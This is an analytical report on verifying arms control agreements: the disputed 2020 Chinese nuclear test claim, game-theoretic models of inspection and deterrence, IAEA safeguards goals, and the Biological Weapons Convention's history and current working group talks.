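On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said that China had used decoupling to hide it and was preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tonnes. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking its test-ban obligations. The State Department had expressed "concerns" in 2019, but its April 2025 report did not mention Chinese tests, as the defence news site TWZ noted.

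China called the charge "completely groundless" and accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries.

The public evidence is a faint tremor. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, about 720 kilometres away. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". The station, PS23, belongs to the CTBTO's network.

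The CTBTO at first seemed to contradict the charge. Floyd stated on 6 February that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test on the day of the alleged test, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding. On 17 February he added that it had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart. The CTBTO said that both were far below the 500-tonne level and that it could not establish their cause with confidence from these data alone. The two statements are compatible, since a station can record a tremor that analysts cannot identify. But Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the organisation did not mention the events in its first statement.

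NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors for nuclear tests, also detected the signal. The signal's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as expected from an explosion, but a small earthquake can look the same when only one good station has recorded it. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, said the institute could neither confirm nor deny a nuclear test (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*).

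SWP makes the fullest independent case for taking the accusation seriously. It argues that two signals 12 seconds apart match neither an earthquake nor a typical mining blast, and that the second could have come from a cavity collapsing after an explosion. The US government estimates the explosion at about 10 tonnes if nothing muffled it. If decoupling muffled it, SWP calculates that the yield would be at least 200 to 400 tonnes, too large for the experiments the treaty permits.

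This last step is partly circular, because the yield is suspiciously large only if China muffled the explosion, which is part of what the argument is supposed to show. The argument also has a problem with location. The CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart, and Osugi notes that they lie more than 100 kilometres from the test site. If the coordinates are accurate, the two signals did not come from the same cavity. They may well be inaccurate, because NORSAR says that nobody can fix the location precisely from so little data. But then the seismic data cannot be used to place the event under the test site either.

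Satellite images do not settle whether China conducted a nuclear test at Lop Nur in 2020. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They caution that China could have tested elsewhere on the large site, or in that area without leaving visible signs. Other analysts have documented new tunnels, roads and explosives storage at Lop Nur between 2020 and 2024, but the American and Russian test sites show similar construction.

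Nobody has reported radioactive traces. The United States may have secret evidence, but Yeaw declined to say whether it does. Based on the public evidence, the event could be a violation that the network was unable to identify or a small earthquake that the United States mistook for one.

SWP suggests that a failure by China to respond openly would be strong grounds for concluding that it tested. China could do more to reassure others. Like Russia, it declined the Biden administration's invitation to send observers to the American test site in Nevada. But secrecy is weak evidence of a particular violation. American officials wrongly inferred from Saddam Hussein's obstruction of inspectors that he was hiding banned weapons.

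If the treaty had been in force, the United States could have asked China for an explanation and then requested an inspection, but even that might not have produced an answer. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council would have had to approve the inspection. The treaty also limits the search area to 1,000 square kilometres and 50 kilometres in any direction, so a single inspection could not have covered both positions that the CTBTO published.

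### What would a small test be worth?

How much the gap in monitoring matters depends on how useful tests below the threshold are. Liang summarises a 2012 assessment of their value by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences. Explosions under 100 tonnes could help a country check the safety of its warheads and develop simple low-yield weapons. Between 100 tonnes and one kiloton, a country could also pursue better designs and test compact weapons. An experiment that barely started a chain reaction would be useful mainly for safety and for checking computer models.

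The most troubling range is from about 100 to 500 tonnes, where a test may be useful to a country and the network may be unable to identify it. Decoupling, which means testing in a cavity to muffle the signal, could extend this range upward. It would also be risky, because the committee concluded that a country could not be sure how much of the signal the cavity would hide.

China has more to learn from very small nuclear tests than its rivals do. It has carried out only 45 known tests, with relatively crude instruments, and it may want smaller warheads or low-yield weapons for a regional war. The United States has far more data and the most advanced computer models. Jill Hruby, who ran the US agency responsible for nuclear warheads until January 2025, says that these tests would provide additional information but that the United States does not need them to maintain its arsenal (The Foreign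 Service Journal, 2026).

Critics of the test ban think this understates the danger. *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2025) quotes a 2019 speech in which the head of US military intelligence said that Russia was probably conducting tests with a nuclear yield and that these would help it improve its weapons. Yeaw argues that countries take such risks only when they expect a significant gain. That is reasonable as a general rule, but it does not establish that China took the risk.

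A country might also have a defensive reason for a very small test. During a testing moratorium in the late 1950s, the United States discovered that one of its warheads might explode in an accident. President Eisenhower approved a series of very small underground tests near Los Alamos to fix the fault, as the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money recounts. Tests can also go wrong, as when an American safety test in December 1957 unexpectedly produced a yield of 500 tonnes. A similar accident in China would break the ban without being part of a weapons programme.

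Paul Nitze's definition of effective verification covers only militarily significant violations, and a single test explosion of 10 tonnes, or even 400, would probably not be one. The growth of China's arsenal from about 300 warheads to 600 in recent years affects the balance of power much more, and no test ban limits the size of an arsenal. A long series of tests in the hundreds of tonnes would be more serious, but each one would give the monitoring network and foreign intelligence agencies another chance to detect the violation.

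To reduce the remaining doubt, Hruby suggested in 2023 that the United States, Russia and China use radiation detectors to observe each other's permitted experiments. Kimball (2026), in *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, supports measures of this kind, which would not require the treaty to be in force. These measures could show that a declared experiment was legal but would reveal nothing about an undeclared one.

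If the United States insists on testing, Rodgers and Bermudez would consider allowing very small explosions, perhaps below 500 tonnes, under transparent monitoring. This would bring the legal limit close to the size of the smallest explosions the network can identify. But it would permit some militarily useful tests. It would also revive the dispute of the 1970s and 1980s, because the parties would again have to agree on whether an explosion was just below or just above the limit.

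### Has any country resumed testing?

No country has announced a nuclear explosion since North Korea's sixth test in 2017. The United States last tested in 1992, and China's last acknowledged test was in 1996. Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing* (2025) reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright said, three days after Trump's announcement, that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions for now.

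The US government has kept open the possibility of a nuclear test. Kimball cites an internal planning document from February 2026 in which the National Nuclear Security Administration, the warhead agency that Hruby once ran, commits to carrying out Trump's testing directive before the end of 2028. The agency could stage a basic test within six to ten months of an order, but a fully instrumented one would take two to three years. Vladimir Putin has said that Russia will respond if the United States or another party to the treaty conducts a test, according to Zakharova (2026) in the Russian state media report *Захарова выразила тревогу из-за подготовки США к ядерным испытаниям*.

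The United States is also trying to improve detection. On 30 September 2026 it set off conventional explosives in a tunnel in Nevada and recorded the effects with seismic, sound, electromagnetic and chemical sensors. NNSA (2026) said the experiment was meant especially to help identify muffled explosions, and referred to the Chinese test as something the United States had already "determined". The new data may help analysts interpret the 2020 recording, but that recording still comes from only one station.

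## How likely must detection be to deter cheating?

A country may be able to hide a violation and still decide not to risk it. The risk of discovery needed to deter it depends on what it would gain by cheating and what it would lose if caught. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, dates the first serious attempts to calculate this to the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies that treated inspection as a game between an inspector and a possible cheat.

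### Inspecting some of the sites

Suppose a country has declared 100 sites and is breaking an agreement at five of them. Inspectors choose 20 sites at random. They miss all five violations only if every one is among the 80 sites they do not visit, and the chance of this is

80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32

They therefore find at least one violation about 68 per cent of the time. In general, if *D* of *N* sites contain violations and inspectors visit *n*, the chance of finding at least one is

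1 − C(*N* − *D*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The simpler formula for a large missile force, 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, would give 64 per cent here. It is slightly too low because it ignores the fact that inspectors do not visit the same site twice.

If the country cheats at only one site, the chance of finding it falls to 20 per cent, the share of sites that inspectors visit. To have a 90 per cent chance, they would have to visit 90 sites. A country can therefore reduce its risk of detection by concentrating its violations. But the risk grows if the violation continues. Inspectors who visit 20 sites chosen at random each year have a 67 per cent chance of finding it within five years.

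These figures apply only to declared sites. Inspectors who sample from the list of declared sites will never find a secret one, however many visits they make. A country that plans its cheating will choose the place where detection is least likely, as Iraq did before 1991 by using undeclared sites. If a country faces a 68 per cent chance of detection at declared sites and 10 per cent at a hidden one, the figure that matters for deterrence is 10 per cent.

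The IAEA now treats the search for undeclared nuclear material as a separate objective from checking declared material. The agency compares what a state reports with what inspectors find and with outside information such as news reports, scientific papers and tips from other governments. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, considers this cross-checking the feature that makes the system work. But inspectors can't calculate a detection probability for it as they can for a random sample, because nobody knows how many hidden sites exist.

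### The IAEA's numerical goals

The IAEA has set numerical goals for declared material. Its 2022 safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. At each facility, inspectors try to establish that no significant quantity has gone missing during an accounting period.

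To decide how many items to check, they use an approximation of the sampling formula:

*n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*D*))

Here *β* is the chance of missing the theft that the IAEA will accept, and *D* is the smallest number of items a state would have to empty to obtain a significant quantity. The IAEA commonly aims for a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 per cent. Suppose a store holds 100 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each. A state would have to empty four of them, so inspectors must check 6 containers for a 20 per cent chance of detection, 16 for 50 per cent and 44 for 90 per cent. If each container held 8 kilograms, they would have to check 90 for a 90 per cent chance.

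A state could instead take 80 grams from every container. Any container the inspectors chose would be short, but only by 4 per cent, so they would need an instrument precise enough to measure the difference. The true detection probability therefore depends on both the chance of choosing a tampered item and the chance of recognising it.

Plants that process powders and liquids are harder to check because measurements of what goes in and what comes out never balance exactly. Suppose measurement errors in a plant's annual balance follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA must decide how large a shortfall to investigate. If it sets this threshold so that measurement error alone would trigger an investigation 1 per cent of the time, it will notice a theft of 8 kilograms only 9 per cent of the time. If it accepts a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it will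 notice the theft 26 per cent of the time. The IAEA's 2001 glossary gave 5 per cent or less as the usual rate, and the 2022 edition gives 1 per cent as an example. Cameras and seals provide other chances to detect a theft.

The IAEA also has goals for how quickly it should detect the theft of a significant quantity. In the 2001 edition, these were one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium ready for processing, three months for such material in used reactor fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. These periods roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The exception is material that is already metal, which a well-prepared state could shape in 7 to 10 days, so it could in principle finish the parts between two monthly inspections.

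All these goals concern detection. The glossary describes deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable" and adds only that it should rise with the IAEA's ability to detect violations. But deterrence also depends on what the state wants.

### Deterring a single violation

Suppose a country would gain *G* if it cheated undetected and lose *L* if others caught it, both compared with compliance. If the detection probability is *p*, cheating is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* on average. The country does better to comply if this is negative, which means that

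*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

Avenhaus derives the same condition in different notation. The probability of detection must exceed 50 per cent if the gain and the loss are equal, 10 per cent if the loss is nine times the gain, and 90 per cent if the gain is nine times the loss.

The IAEA's 20 per cent detection level deters a state only if its gain from cheating would be less than a quarter of its loss from being caught. The 90 per cent level deters almost any state that has something to lose, but perhaps not one that believes its survival depends on having a bomb. No single level is right for every country, but Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) recall in *Inspection Games over Time* that IAEA administrators tried to avoid judging the incentives of individual states. The American statistician Carl Bennett remarked that they wanted "a technical solution of a political problem".

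The condition assumes that a country caught cheating loses what it hoped to gain. If others discover the violation too late, the country keeps *G* but still suffers the penalty *L*. Cheating is then worth *G* − *pL*, so *p* must exceed *G*/*L* to deter it. When the gain is larger than the penalty, even certain detection doesn't deter cheating. This is why Paul Nitze's definition of effective verification includes a time limit.

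### The inspection game

Inspectors choose how hard to look, and the other side anticipates their choice, so the detection probability is not fixed, as assumed so far. Avenhaus illustrates this with ticket inspections on public transport in Munich. If the fine is 20 times the fare, a passenger gains nothing on average by dodging once inspectors check one passenger in 20. But if everyone pays, the inspectors collect no fines and the operator is tempted to dismiss them, after which passengers have no reason to pay. The two sides end up in a balance where some passengers dodge and inspectors check some passengers, because neither universal honesty nor universal dodging is stable.

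Avenhaus and Morton Canty developed the arms control version of this game. The inspector would most like the state to comply, and would rather catch a violation than miss one. Inspections can also produce false alarms, which are costly for both sides. If the inspector were sure that the state was complying, an inspection could bring only false alarms, so the inspector would stop. The state could then cheat safely. In equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour, the state cheats with a small probability *x*, where

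1/*x* = 1 + (*B*/*E*) × (*p*/*α*)

Suppose an inspector's gain from catching a violation, rather than missing it, is ten times its loss from a false alarm. If detection is 50 per cent likely and false alarms occur 5 per cent of the time, the state cheats about 1 per cent of the time.

The inspector can do better by giving up some freedom. In *Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter of their book *Compliance Quantified*, Avenhaus and Canty study an inspector who announces a strategy in advance and credibly commits to it. Such an inspector will not relax when the state behaves well, so the state has no reason to wait for an opportunity. It complies if

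*p* > (*G* + *αF*) / (*G* + *L*)

where *F* is what a false accusation costs a state that has done nothing wrong. The extra term appears because compliance no longer guarantees that the state will stay out of trouble.

Under this arrangement the inspector should accept just enough false alarms to make cheating unattractive. If a state caught stealing from the plant with the uncertain plutonium balance would lose three times what it hoped to gain, a detection probability slightly above 25 per cent would deter it. With the accounts as the only check, the inspector could reach that probability by accepting a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, but not 1 per cent. An inspectorate that tries hard to avoid false accusations may therefore make violations more likely.

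### When to inspect

The timing of inspections matters as well as their number. Avenhaus and Krieger analyse a facility where a thorough stock-taking at the end of the year is certain to reveal any theft. With no other inspection, a state that steals material on 1 January has 12 months before anyone knows. If the inspector adds one inspection at the end of March, June or September, and the state cannot predict which, the best plan is to choose these dates with probabilities of one third, one half and one sixth. The state can then expect at most five and a half months before discovery, whenever it starts.

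Most of this improvement comes from the extra inspection itself, since even a fixed visit at the end of June would limit the delay to six months. In this example, how reliably the inspection detects thefts matters more than whether its timing is unpredictable. If it would miss half of all thefts, the expected delay rises to eight months even with the best random timing.

The best inspection dates do not depend on how much the state wants the material, so inspectors can choose them without knowing its motives. But because inspectors can only guess at those motives, they cannot tell whether even the best schedule is good enough to deter the state from cheating.

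A state that can count inspections knows when none are left. Suppose an inspector has one visit to use in two months, and a state that is caught would lose as much as it hoped to gain. If the inspector tosses a coin to choose the month, the state does best to wait, because half the time the visit takes place in the first month and the state can cheat freely in the second. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives a general solution to this problem. In this example, the inspector should visit in the first month with a probability of only one third, which reduces the state's expected gain from a half to a third of what undetected cheating would bring. If the inspector commits to this schedule, the state complies until the visit has been used, but it still cheats afterwards.

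Annual quotas create the same weakness. Under New START, a side that had hosted all 18 of the year's inspections by October would have known that no more could come before the new treaty year, although it could still have been monitored by satellite. An inspector should therefore keep a visit in reserve for as long as possible.

### When countries deal with each other repeatedly

Governments usually expect to deal with each other for years, so a country that cheats today puts future cooperation at risk. Suppose two countries each receive a benefit of 3 in every year that both comply with an agreement, and 1 in every year after it collapses. A country that cheats while the other complies receives 5 that year. Each country values a benefit next year at 90 per cent of the same benefit this year, and the agreement ends for good if cheating is detected.

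Call these benefits *c* for mutual restraint, *d* for collapse and *t* for cheating, and let *δ* be the discount factor of 0.9. Cooperation holds if

*t* − *c* ≤ *δp*(*c* − *d*) / (1 − *δ*)

The left side is the immediate gain from cheating, which is 2. The right side is the chance of detection multiplied by 18, the present value of losing 2 in every later year. A detection probability of 2/18, or about 11 per cent, is therefore enough to deter cheating. A country that is caught keeps what it gained in the year it cheated. Its penalty is the loss of future cooperation, which no outside authority has to impose.

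False alarms weaken this result considerably. If the two countries mistake compliance for cheating 5 per cent of the time, the required detection probability becomes

*p* ≥ *α* + (*t* − *c*)[1 − *δ*(1 − *α*)] / [*δ*(*c* − *d*)]

which is about 21 per cent. It rises for two reasons. A complying country now has a 5 per cent chance of losing the agreement anyway, so only the additional risk from cheating deters it. The agreement is also worth less, because on average it lasts only 20 years before an error destroys it. Its total discounted value to each country falls from 30 to about 24, compared with 10 if there had never been an agreement.

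### Punishment that ends

The two countries could agree to resume cooperation after a while. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies such an arrangement among companies that secretly agree to restrict production to keep prices high. Each company can see the market price but not how much the others produce, and the price may drop because somebody has cheated or because customers are buying less. In the model, when the price falls below an agreed trigger price, all the companies compete normally for a fixed time and then return to the agreement.

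If the arrangement is well designed, no company ever cheats, and weak demand sets off every price war. The companies know this but start the price war anyway, because if they ignored low prices, each of them could profit by producing more. Occasional breakdowns may therefore help keep an agreement working, and do not necessarily mean it has failed.

Limited punishment in the earlier example has the following effects.

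| Response to an alarm | False-alarm rate | Detection probability needed | Value to each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation ends for good | 0% | 11% | 30.0 |
| Cooperation ends for good | 5% | 21% | 23.8 |
| Cooperation stops for 10 years | 5% | 27% | 25.5 |
| Cooperation stops for 5 years | 5% | 37% | 26.9 |
| Cooperation stops for 3 years | 5% | 51% | 27.8 |

A shorter punishment reduces the harm from each false alarm, which makes the agreement worth more. It also deters less, so monitoring has to be better. If cooperation stopped for only one year, even certain detection would not deter cheating. Countries therefore need good monitoring to use shorter punishments. Otherwise, they have to threaten severe ones and accept the harm when a false alarm triggers them.

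Rival states that cannot monitor each other well can also make their agreement less ambitious. Green and Porter note that colluding companies may do best by restricting production less than a monopoly would, because each then has less to gain by cheating and they need fewer and shorter price wars to deter it. Rival states might likewise prefer a generous limit on a weapon to a strict one.

These companies all see the same price, so they agree on when a punishment starts and ends. A government, however, may base its suspicions on secret intelligence that the other side has never seen, so what it intends as a punishment may look to the other side like an unprovoked violation. Later work suggests that this problem does not always prevent cooperation. *Efficient Collusion with Private Monitoring* (Kosenok, 2005) shows that two companies can sustain full cooperation when each sees only its own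 noisy signal, as long as the range of the noise is not too large.

People may not forgive as the theory recommends. In an experiment reported in *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, monitoring greatly helped participants to cooperate, but once cooperation had broken down, their behaviour fitted permanent price wars better than temporary ones. If governments behave the same way, the second row of the table may be more realistic than the rows below it.

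### How often is an alarm genuine?

Suppose that 1 per cent of countries cheat in a given year, and that monitors detect 90 per cent of the cheating countries but also raise a false alarm about 5 per cent of the complying ones. In 2,000 yearly assessments, they would detect 18 of the 20 cases of cheating and raise false alarms in 99 of the 1,980 cases of compliance. Only 18 of the 117 alarms, or about 15 per cent, would be genuine.

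The figure is this low, even though the system catches nine cheats out of ten, because complying countries vastly outnumber cheats, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Successful deterrence lowers the figure further, since it leaves fewer real violations to find. When there is no alarm, the probability that a country is cheating falls from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

If monitors could lower the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent without missing more violations, the share of alarms that are genuine would rise to 48 per cent. The result depends just as much on how likely cheating seemed beforehand. If a government already sees a 20 per cent chance that a rival is cheating, an alarm at the original false-alarm rate raises that to 82 per cent. Two governments can therefore reason correctly from the same evidence and reach very different conclusions.

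Governments should respond to an alarm even when the probability of cheating is only 15 per cent, because they would deter nobody if they were known to ignore alarms. The companies in Green and Porter's model respond for the same reason. Governments can also run a second check. If it has the same error rates and also produces an alarm, the probability of cheating rises from 15 to 77 per cent, provided the two checks are independent. Repeated seismic measurements of Soviet nuclear tests were not independent, because they all relied on the same mistaken correction for the rock. After an alarm, an on-site inspection is more useful than a repeated measurement because it relies on a different kind of evidence.

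### Where the calculations fail

Repeated play can deter cheating because a country that cheats still needs the other side's cooperation afterwards. It no longer does if a single violation permanently changes the balance of power. In the example, a country loses 18 if the agreement ends, so if cheating were worth more than 21 instead of 5, even certain detection afterwards would not deter it.

Frequent checks may catch a cheat in time if the project has several stages. A state that needs four separate thefts of plutonium to make a bomb, with a 20 per cent chance of detection each time, has a 59 per cent chance of being caught before it finishes. Von Stengel models a series of thefts in which the last may bring the largest reward. He assumes that the penalty grows in proportion to the reward, but real penalties may not. Other countries can threaten a state with sanctions or even war over its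 first stolen kilogram, but they may be more cautious once it has a bomb. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds that, for a pause in AI development, deterrence requires more monitoring as the time left to respond shrinks.

For detection to deter cheating, others must also act on it. Suppose they punish a proven violation with probability *s*, and otherwise let the cheater keep its gain. Deterring a single violation then requires *ps* > *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the gain and the loss are equal and others respond less than half the time, no amount of monitoring is enough to deter cheating. Punishment often hurts those who impose it, too. In the repeated game, both sides would be better off after a violation if they forgave it and continued, but if each expects forgiveness, the threat of punishment won't deter either of them.

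Finally, the people who decide whether to cheat may have left office by the time the penalty takes effect. Suppose a leader has a 20 per cent chance of losing power each year and does not care what happens afterwards. The discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.72, and the required detection probability rises from 11 to 39 per cent, or to 49 per cent with the false alarms included. Generals, officials and political parties usually expect to be around for longer and may restrain such a leader. If they cannot, a penalty that takes effect within months will deter cheating better than the gradual loss of a valuable agreement.

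## What can a ban achieve with no inspections at all?

A country that breaks a ban without inspections still risks being caught. A scientist may defect, a factory may leak, or a foreign intelligence agency may happen to find evidence. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has relied on this kind of detection for half a century. A 2015 pledge by the United States and China not to steal trade secrets by hacking also relied on it.

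### Why the ban on biological weapons had no inspectors

Members of the convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. They also give up the equipment for using them as weapons. The treaty does not list forbidden germs, so it covers new ones too. But the same anthrax culture may be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant, so a violation depends partly on intent. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

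Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, because talks that also covered chemical weapons were making no progress. In November 1969, before there was any treaty, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the American stockpile destroyed. His advisers thought the weapons were slow and unpredictable, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It also had an interest in discouraging poorer countries from acquiring a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

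The Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty in 1971 but would not accept inspectors. Few Western officials thought inspectors could tell a weapons plant from a vaccine plant anyway. The United States could still sign safely, by Paul Nitze's later standard, if a secret Soviet programme would bring no real military advantage.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons for decades and greatly expanded its programme after signing the treaty. Much of the new research took place under Biopreparat, an organisation set up in the early 1970s that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak. He said that a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have produced 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of wartime operation.

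The first strong sign of the programme was an accident in April 1979 that caused at least 66 deaths from anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, the United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory, and foreign scientists disagreed for more than a decade. In 1992 a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was able to visit the city and map where the victims had been on the day of the suspected leak. Most had been in a narrow strip directly downwind of a military compound, and farm animals had died in villages further along the same line.

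By then Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, had revealed much more. He defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme to British intelligence. Britain and the United States confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. The hosts kept them out of some rooms by claiming a quarantine. At one site a technician admitted to working on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted him. The visitors left convinced that the programme was offensive, which suggests that even obstructed inspections can expose a very large programme when inspectors know where to go.

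Pasechnik defected seventeen years after the treaty was signed. Even a 5 per cent chance of such a disclosure each year would have meant a 58 per cent chance over that period (1 − 0.95¹⁷ ≈ 0.58). A programme with thousands of employees is therefore likely to be exposed eventually, but perhaps far too late for others to respond.

The Soviet Union would almost certainly have made these weapons without the treaty, since it was making them before. The United States probably would not have, since it had given them up on its own. Critics warn that unverified bans create false comfort, but that comfort did not lead the United States to give up an arsenal it would otherwise have kept. It more likely led the United States to neglect vaccines, defences and intelligence on Soviet biology, since a government that believes a threat has gone is less likely to spend money on countering it.

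Without inspections, the Soviet side also had little reassurance that the United States was complying. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed it was cheating too. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured American sites on a return visit and found no weapons programme. Earlier visits might not have persuaded the Soviet leadership to stop, but they would have made the main justification for its programme harder to believe.

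The treaty mattered most after the secret programme was exposed. It let Britain and the United States accuse Moscow of breaking a promise, when otherwise they could only have objected to the weapons. Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in April 1992. That September the three governments agreed on further visits, but the arrangement broke down within a few years without giving Britain and the United States access to Russia's military laboratories. The US State Department's recent compliance reports assess that Russia still has an offensive programme and that North Korea has one too.

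### The protocol that failed in 2001

Revelations about the Soviet Union and Iraq persuaded members to try to add inspections. From 1995 they negotiated a legally binding protocol, and in March 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, presented a compromise text. It combined compulsory declarations of relevant sites, visits to check them, and investigations that a member could request if it suspected another. Its supporters wanted to make any government considering a weapons programme less sure that it could hide one, though they did not expect the protocol to catch every violation.

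On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text of the biological weapons protocol. He said it would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put national security and confidential business information at risk (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). He also argued that it would do little to deter countries seeking biological weapons. The Arms Control Association reported that the United States was "unable to support the current text, even with changes" and would not endorse further talks on the same approach. Mahley told reporters that the ban itself remained a "solemn obligation" for all 143 countries then party to it (USINFO, 2001).

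Belgium, replying for the European Union and its associated states, disputed the American view that the protocol's drawbacks would outweigh its benefits, according to the Acronym Institute. In *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, Pearson, Dando and Sims note that more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the talks had just backed Tóth's text as the basis for a decision. Those countries may have been less enthusiastic than their backing implied. The Acronym Institute also reported that some diplomats suspected delegations of endorsing the text to "score cheap points" because they knew the United States was about to reject it.

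Two weeks before the rejection, the congressional subcommittee that heard Mahley (2001), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, also heard James Leonard argue for the protocol. Leonard, who had led the American delegation in the convention's negotiations, conceded that the protocol had clear imperfections but said that completing it would enhance American security.

Both sides had evidence. Shortly before the rejection, a US defence agency secretly built a small germ plant in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment to learn whether terrorists could do the same without attracting attention. They apparently could, and inspectors working from a list of declared sites would have had little chance of finding such a plant. The protocol was better suited to detecting programmes on the Soviet scale, with large fermenters, test chambers and thousands of staff. The Nevada project also helps explain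 American worries about secrecy, because it was one of several biodefence projects, revealed by The New York Times in September 2001, that foreign inspectors might well have mistaken for weapons work.

The two sides also judged the protocol by different standards, as the two sides in the New START debate later did. Mahley asked whether it could verify compliance, while its supporters asked whether it would be better than nothing. By the supporters' standard, even a modest chance of detection is worth having, provided that false alarms and lost secrets do not do more harm. Nobody had a reliable estimate of that harm. The protocol might have failed even without the American rejection, because several countries were still demanding looser export controls on biological equipment as a condition of their agreement.

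### Yearly reports that few countries read

The convention's only formal tool for transparency is a set of voluntary yearly reports called confidence-building measures, which members agreed on in 1986. A country fills in six forms describing its high-security laboratories and biodefence research, unusual disease outbreaks, scientific exchanges, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants.

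Participation was poor for decades. According to *BWC confidence building measures*, no more than half the members reported in any year before 2021, partly because members disagreed over whether they had to take part. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) gives totals of 106 reports in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, about 60 per cent of the convention's 189 members. By mid-August 2025 another 102 had arrived, 14 more than at the same point a year earlier.

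The number of members that had never reported fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025, according to a briefing by Daniel Feakes, who heads the convention's small secretariat (United Nations, 2025). Only 63 countries had reported in each of the previous six years. Feakes attributed some of the difficulty in reporting to short deadlines, a lack of staff, and officials who have no legal power to demand information from other parts of their own government.

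Even a complete set of reports would not verify compliance, because nobody checks them. The Soviet Union submitted reports from the first year without mentioning its weapons programme. About 65 per cent of the 2025 reports were open only to other governments, which rarely read them. In a secretariat survey of about 60 officials responsible for the convention in their countries, 7 per cent said they regularly read other countries' reports, and 59 per cent said they hardly ever or never did.

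A false report can still help investigators. If a country declares that it has no high-security laboratories and a defector or satellite image then reveals one, other countries can ask about that specific contradiction. The IAEA has analysts who compare state declarations with outside information in this way, but the convention's secretariat has four full-time staff and no mandate to analyse the reports.

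### The working group before the 2027 review

Members did not formally return to verification until 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the convention. The group decides by consensus and is due to report to the next review conference in 2027. It missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025. That December, the members' annual meeting could not agree on its rules of procedure, according to the BWC's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025).

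The working group does not propose inspections. Under the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), members would set up a second group to develop verification measures, "including possible legally-binding measures". It would consider:

- compulsory declarations
- checks both at sites and from a distance
- rapid investigation of alleged violations
- a permanent organisation to run the system

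The draft also encourages countries to hold voluntary trial inspections with industry. The second group would report to the review conference after next, expected in 2032. Even if members accept this plan, there will probably be no inspectors before the 2030s.

By the end of its August 2026 session, the working group had provisionally agreed on 93.5 per cent of its text. The remaining disputes are harder to resolve than that figure suggests, because any country can still reject the whole report. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, describes how delegates settled most of the list of verification topics but disagreed about export controls and about which future decisions would require consensus. The United States had raised questions about the words "legally-binding", and India wanted any system to treat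 all members equally. Iran and Russia had objected most often to the general direction of the talks.

The final session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding" without an agreement.

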